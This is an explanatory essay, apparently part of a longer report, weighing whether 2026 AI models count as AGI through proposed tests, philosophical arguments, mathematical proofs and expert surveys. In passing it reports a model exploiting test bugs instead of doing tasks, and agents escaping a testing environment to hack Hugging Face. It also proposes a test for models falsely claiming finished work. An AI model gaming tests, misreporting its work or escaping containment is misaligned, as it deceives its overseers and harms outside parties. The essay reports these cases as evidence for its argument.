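The Riemann hypothesis also shows the value of naming a test in advance, even informally. In 2023 Bubeck had wondered what people would make of a machine-checked proof of it that no human could follow, and the actual proof runs to 250,000 pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as saying that people could reasonably ask whether AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. They can't reasonably ask that about the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance.

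But nobody had said how much human help was acceptable. Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. Others may reply that mathematicians need colleagues too. A written rule about human involvement, like the one in the bet, would have narrowed that argument considerably.

### What to test next

The most obvious candidate is **learning over months**. Forrester credits Astra with learning during a session but says that "the learning dies with the run", and that models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months as a colleague does. A tester could give a model a job in January, correct its mistakes, and measure its work in June against a fresh copy of the same model doing the same tasks. Any difference in their results would come from what the first copy had learned, whether it kept that in notes or in its own network. The main drawback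 is that the test takes months, and the company may well replace the model before it ends.

**Open-ended invention** is on ARC Prize's list, along with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Invention is hard to score because a new idea has no answer key. When METR tried a small version, asking models to invent new tests of AI, its staff had to judge the results themselves. Testers also need to choose the human standard carefully, because few people make an important discovery. Most can improvise a toy from a cardboard box or find a way round a broken zip, so tests could require inventions of that size.

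**Reliability** is easier to score but takes many attempts to measure. A model that gets each task right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a mistake. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000. People make mistakes too, so those in the human baseline would have to do the same tedious work.

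A test of **honest completion** would check whether a model reports that it hasn't finished a task. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the tests instead of doing the task. A tester could mix 60 possible tasks with 40 impossible ones, such as a request to match a function name that nobody supplied. Suppose two models each complete 50 of the possible tasks. One reports 50 successes and explains what went wrong with the rest, while the other reports 100 successes. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but anyone who used the second model would have to check everything it did. People sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't, so this test needs a human baseline too.

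## The arguments for and against calling current models AGI

Some philosophers would say a model only imitates intelligence even if it passed all of these tests. Others think models had already done enough by early 2026 to count as AGI.

### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most careful argument that current models are AGI in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February. The four academics work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

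Chen and colleagues start from how people judge each other. People talk to a new colleague, watch her solve problems and conclude that she is intelligent, because that explains what she does better than luck or trickery would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and Chen and colleagues apply it to LLMs. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM* summarizes the evidence: LLMs solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in several fields, write working programs and carry skills from one field to another. Chen and colleagues argue that if this behaviour would be convincing in a person, it is unfair to demand more from a machine. Daily Nous quotes their remark that people get credit for general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

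Chen and colleagues build their case gradually through three tiers of evidence. According to Johnson, the second tier requires doctoral-level problem solving, gold-medal performance at an olympiad, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues don't require the third tier, revolutionary discovery, because hardly any human reaches it.

They also say that general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own subjects, or cover every task, since no person can do everything. Nor does it have to work the way a human brain does or exceed human ability. These exclusions answer many casual objections. A chatbot's silly mistake, for example, doesn't prove that it isn't intelligent, because people make silly mistakes too.

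The argument assumes that people have general intelligence. Goldfeder (2026) thinks human intelligence is specialized, and that calling it general is circular. When we say that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, or that people can train for anything from plumbing to chess, we are counting only things that humans do. Intelligent bats might consider echolocation a basic skill and think humans narrow for lacking it. This is a good objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to claims about AGI, because most definitions require only the human range of abilities.

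*Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in Nature may be yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. GPT-5 fitted that description, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, and a plain yes or no would leave out most of what people want to know about such a system.

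### Two announcements in September 2026

Brockman and Huang made the same claim as Chen and colleagues but gave much less argument for it. On 3 September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He thought that in a couple of years people would date the arrival of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra.

Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that Nvidia supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's statement is therefore weak evidence, though it could still be true. OpenAI's official account didn't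 use the term, and Altman had recently said that AGI was "sort of" here while calling it an "irrelevant marketing term".

AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web says Brockman did use one of OpenAI's own definitions, which describes AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans such systems are smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Nobody can check the claim under that definition until someone answers those questions.

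AGI Society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed, and found that some tests had no Astra results. The only results for Turing's game, for example, came from earlier GPT models.

Ben Goertzel, a sceptic, tried Astra and told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is still quite a concession, because Goertzel has worked on AI for decades and a typical adult could not do most of what he does. But his assessment covers only the tasks he gave the model, which presumably did not include everyday ones such as childcare.

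### Does it matter how a model gets its answers?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room while people outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses a rulebook in English to choose which symbols to pass back, and the rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, even though he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their form (syntax) without understanding their meaning (semantics).

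Feser (2026) applies this argument to LLMs in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, whose tricks may get more convincing every year but will never become real magic. On this view, Chen and colleagues are wrong to weigh evidence at all, because anyone who knows how LLMs work already knows that they can only imitate intelligence.

The usual reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, so that the whole system was in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have been arguing about this for over forty years.

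Most claims about AGI don't depend on whether a system really understands what it does. Gubrud and Goertzel both defined the term without requiring consciousness, and OpenAI's charter defines it only by the work a system can do. A system that did every office job well without "really" understanding any of them would meet that definition for office work. Chen and colleagues have to show more, because they say that the models are intelligent and not merely useful. They write that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The philosopher Ali Hasan, commenting on the Daily Nous post, noted that this conflicts with the Chinese Room argument, which they don't address.

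Feser's position is hard to test. He accepts that developers can fix the errors that reveal a program's lack of intelligence, but says the result is just a better simulation. A commenter on his post asked whether there was anything computers would never be able to do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, the dispute may matter a great deal for ethics, but an employer can't use it to learn what a model can do.

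In the other classic example, from the philosopher Ned Block, programmers write down a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and a machine looks up the right one each time. The machine would pass any Turing Test of that length, although it has no more intelligence than a phone book. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised this example against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous.

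Such a table would be enormous. Suppose the judge always has 1,000 sensible things to say. A conversation with four messages from the judge can then go 1,000⁴ ways, or a trillion, and one with 20 messages can go 10⁶⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the Sun. An LLM with a few trillion adjustable numbers can't store all those replies, so it has to work most of them out.

Maudlin considers the size of the lookup table irrelevant, because the table only has to be possible in principle to show that the right behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. It does show that, but Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Size matters a lot when comparing explanations for that behaviour, because it rules out a complete lookup table as the explanation for what LLMs do.

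Maudlin's better point is that a judgment about whether something is intelligent should use everything known about it. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but would look more carefully in a town full of people who make convincing fake fruit. Similarly, a short conversation is enough to judge a person, because people have the usual brain and upbringing. A machine trained on human writing might sound intelligent for other reasons, so asking for more evidence is not biased.

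How much more depends on what the rival explanation predicts. Suppose a model that only copies would solve a fresh problem 10% of the time, and one that understands the subject would solve it 80% of the time. Each correct answer then makes the odds of understanding eight times better. If someone starts out thinking the odds are 10,000 to 1 against, five correct answers to unrelated problems change them to:

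$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 8^5 \approx 3.3$$

That is about 3 to 1 in favour of understanding. Maudlin's doubt raises the amount of evidence needed, but enough new problems can overcome it. Problems from the training data don't help, because a model that only copies would solve those too. No evidence could change the odds for Feser, because the perfect simulation he describes gives the same answers as real intelligence.

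In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as two black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, so intelligence is the best explanation available. But engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of what they do. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that this mechanism can't fully account for.

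But the principle explains less than he suggests. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predict the next token, yet on the same 360 planning problems, GPT-3.5 solved none and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The difference must lie in what training produced inside each network, which researchers understand poorly. "We do not understand why we were successful," says Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature piece. Vannacci's standard would also leave no reason to call people intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every step of human thought, because a known mechanism would then account for everything people do.

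Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus also replied in Nature, with a more practical version of the objection. They look for cases in which a different process makes a visible difference. In one of their examples, a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen. The pigeons gave the right answers, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

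A more recent example compares how LLMs and people rate the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings were often the same, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models still gave confident ratings. Testers can repeat this comparison with each new model, which makes it more useful than the Chinese Room. It is also evidence from behaviour, because the difference appeared in the models' stated confidence, which an accuracy score alone would not have measured.

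### Reliability when something is new

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant flexible ability that holds up in new situations, and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of it. They cite a 2025 study of medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the test. A model that names the right disease without seeing the scan must be relying on something else, such as the wording of the question, and may fail when a real patient's case is worded differently.

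Chen and colleagues answer complaints about the models' errors by saying that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher, replied on Daily Nous that the models' mistakes can be completely different from human ones. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. The second complaint is more serious. If a colleague is wrong 5% of the time, others can check only her doubtful answers if she knows which ones they are, but they have to check everything if she doesn't.

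Some sceptics, however, understate the progress LLMs have made. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including planning, generalization and reliability, and says that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. That claim is no longer defensible for planning, given the results on disguised Blocksworld, or for generalization, given Astra's results on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games.

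The objection about reliability has held up better. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But the models should be compared with a person who is new to the job, and most people are unreliable in their first week.

### Small problems, then the Riemann hypothesis

In early 2026, the sceptics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus gave a reasonable reply to people who cited mathematics as evidence of AGI. They acknowledged that LLMs had solved some of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but said that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had heard of them, not because they were deep. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they attributed the results mainly to fast searching and recombining of existing techniques.

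The results since then look very different:

| 2026 | Problem | How long it was open | What solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture (disproved) | 80 years | An OpenAI model |
| September | Navier–Stokes | A Millennium Prize Problem since 2000 | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Since 1859 | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | Since the late 1970s | AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI |

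The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. VP ≠ VNP is about two similar-looking calculations on a grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Computers can work out the determinant quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

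These problems are well known, so the claim that AI can solve only minor ones is now false. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

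The claim about recombining old techniques is harder to settle. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they are right, Alpöge's proof contains one or the other. But the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and mathematicians are still looking for the ideas in it. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that no new techniques or concepts had emerged so far as he had heard, but he was writing two days after the announcement, which left little time to study a proof of that length.

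The proof's length is a poor guide to whether it relied on brute force. Alpöge first said that the proof was over 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and the real figure is about 60,000. Alpöge had made the proof long on purpose and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, which the AI proofs have not done. Mathematicians have good reason to care about such insight, but its absence doesn't count against the ability of whatever found the proof, just as a chess player can find a winning move without being able to explain it.

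Marcus has a better argument about how far the result generalizes. Lean can check mathematics automatically, and Alpöge and Claude could build on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics. Business and biology have no comparable tools. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing feat that led to little outside chess. The comparison understates Claude's range, since Claude can also write programs and plan a newsletter. But business plans still can't be checked the way proofs can, and Williams suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

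The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that models can perform at the highest level in a difficult subject, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could run a small office.

The proofs also aren't evidence about every model. AGI Society points out that the internal OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra. The proof shows that OpenAI's methods can go further than Astra, so a later product may have the same ability, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. Likewise, anyone who cites the Riemann proof in favour of a Claude model on sale has to show that this model produced it. Combining the best results of several systems describes an imaginary AGI that nobody can use, much as nobody can hire three people as one person.

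### Learning after training

Critics have objected since GPT-4 that models don't learn from experience as people do, and Bubeck agreed. A new employee who is unreliable in her first week is usually much better by the third month, while a model starts every session the same unless someone has saved notes for it.

David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doesn't think such a condition means someone lacks general intelligence. The famous amnesia case of Henry Molaison supports his view. Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, but he still did well on intelligence tests.

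The comparison with Molaison helps Chen and colleagues less than it seems to, because he could no longer learn a new job or live by himself. They define AGI as a system that can handle nearly every mental task people can, and nearly every adult can get to know a job, a neighbourhood or a colleague's habits over several months. By that definition, a model that can't do this has a serious gap, however people would judge Molaison's intelligence.

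Notes narrow the gap, as GPT-5.6's log did in NetHack. How much they help depends on how much of a job someone can write down. A list of suppliers is easy to record, but a waiter would have trouble writing down how to tell when diners want to be left alone.

### Goals and initiative

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also object that LLMs have no persistent goals and need people to set their tasks and correct the results. Chen and colleagues accept that even coding agents usually act only when a user starts them. They reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question accurately, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not required for intelligence.

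Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, found this far too quick. He thinks general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. An oracle that only answers questions never has to do either.

Choosing a goal is different from working out how to reach it, and models now do a lot of the latter. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a profitable business, for example, it came up with the newsletter itself. Agents sometimes take more initiative than anyone wants. Information Age reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. People had started those agents, so the incident doesn't show that the agents chose their ultimate purpose, but they didn't wait for instructions at each step.

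Most people at work also pursue goals that somebody else set. An accountant isn't less intelligent because her clients decide which accounts she prepares. Legg and Hutter's formal definition, which the three critics cite, doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals either. In their formula, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent only has to be good at collecting it.

The objection is stronger under OpenAI's definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems". A model that needs a person to notice every problem and judge every result doesn't meet that definition, however well it solves the problems it is given.

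### Data and computing power

Joscha Bach, a veteran AGI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer even a simple question. A child may hear around a hundred million words by age 13, while LLMs train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many.

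Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years is just as good as one who needed a single year. That is true of their chess, but the faster learner would probably do better if both took up Go. Bach and Chollet define intelligence by how well a system learns, while Chen and colleagues define it by what a system can do now.

Even for learning, a fair comparison is difficult. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow. But the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and evolution shaped her brain long before that. Some of an LLM's training makes up for what a baby is born with. Nobody knows how much, so we can't tell how much of the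 ten-thousandfold difference is real inefficiency.

A better test is how fast a trained model learns something new. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person who finished them. So a model that needed a huge amount of training data can still learn quickly once trained, at least in small games.

Bach's standard is also higher than human level. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than people, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. His complaint is a good reason to think that much better designs are possible, but a weaker one for denying that current models have reached the level of an ordinary adult.

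### Bodies and the physical world

Some critics think a mind needs a body. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that children first learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and that this experience later supports abstract reasoning. Language models learn patterns from text instead, so they don't understand concepts the way people do.

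Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life interacted with the world almost entirely through text and a speech synthesizer. Conner objects that Hawking still had a body. He had also grown up able to run and pick things up, so his example shows that a mind can keep working without much movement, but not that it could have developed without a body.

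People severely paralysed from birth are a better example. Many grow up with ordinary intelligence, so walking and handling things can't be essential to it. But they still see, hear and feel the world, whereas a model trained only on text does not.

Models without experience of the world have produced mathematical results that make it hard to believe such experience is necessary for abstract thought. Reasoning about space and movement is a more plausible weakness. Duffy cites research suggesting that training mainly on text limits the models' spatial reasoning, but he thinks models also trained on images may overcome this, as earlier chatbots overcame their trouble with arithmetic.

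Whether physical skill counts depends on the definition. The Levels of AGI scale excludes it. Gubrud's description includes running a factory, and "most economically valuable work" may well include plumbing and nursing, which involve physical tasks that a chatbot can explain but not do.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about errors by pointing to people's false memories, the one about initiative with an oracle, the one about slow learning with a chess master, and the one about bodies with Hawking. Each comparison shows that a single limitation doesn't rule out general intelligence. But Hawking had initiative, and the chess master can remember last week. No person has all these limitations at once, so the comparisons don't show that a system with all of them would have general intelligence.

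### What surveys of experts found

Sceptics often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still used the figure in October 2026. But the survey reflects opinion from before GPT-5 came out, when the best models scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2. The question was also only about scaling, so a respondent could doubt that more data and bigger networks would be enough and still expect the labs to find a method that was.

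A newer survey uses a more useful question. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, and asked them to forecast when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that most of the experts expect this before 2100, with a median date of 2050.

That is a weaker rejection of the claim that AGI is already here than it sounds, because the definition was demanding. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the system had to outperform experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. Chen and colleagues require much less, so a member of the panel could agree with everything they say about current models and still answer 2050.

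The survey also predates all the mathematical results in the table. It ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, almost four months before Astra. The institute's superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and one was. That is a reason to run a new survey before relying on the 2050 date. It doesn't make the superforecasters bad at forecasting, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

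Lee compares LEAP with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. In October, the report predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee asks how he will grade this one. LEAP's organizers will be able to count the experts' votes, although a majority of experts can be wrong.
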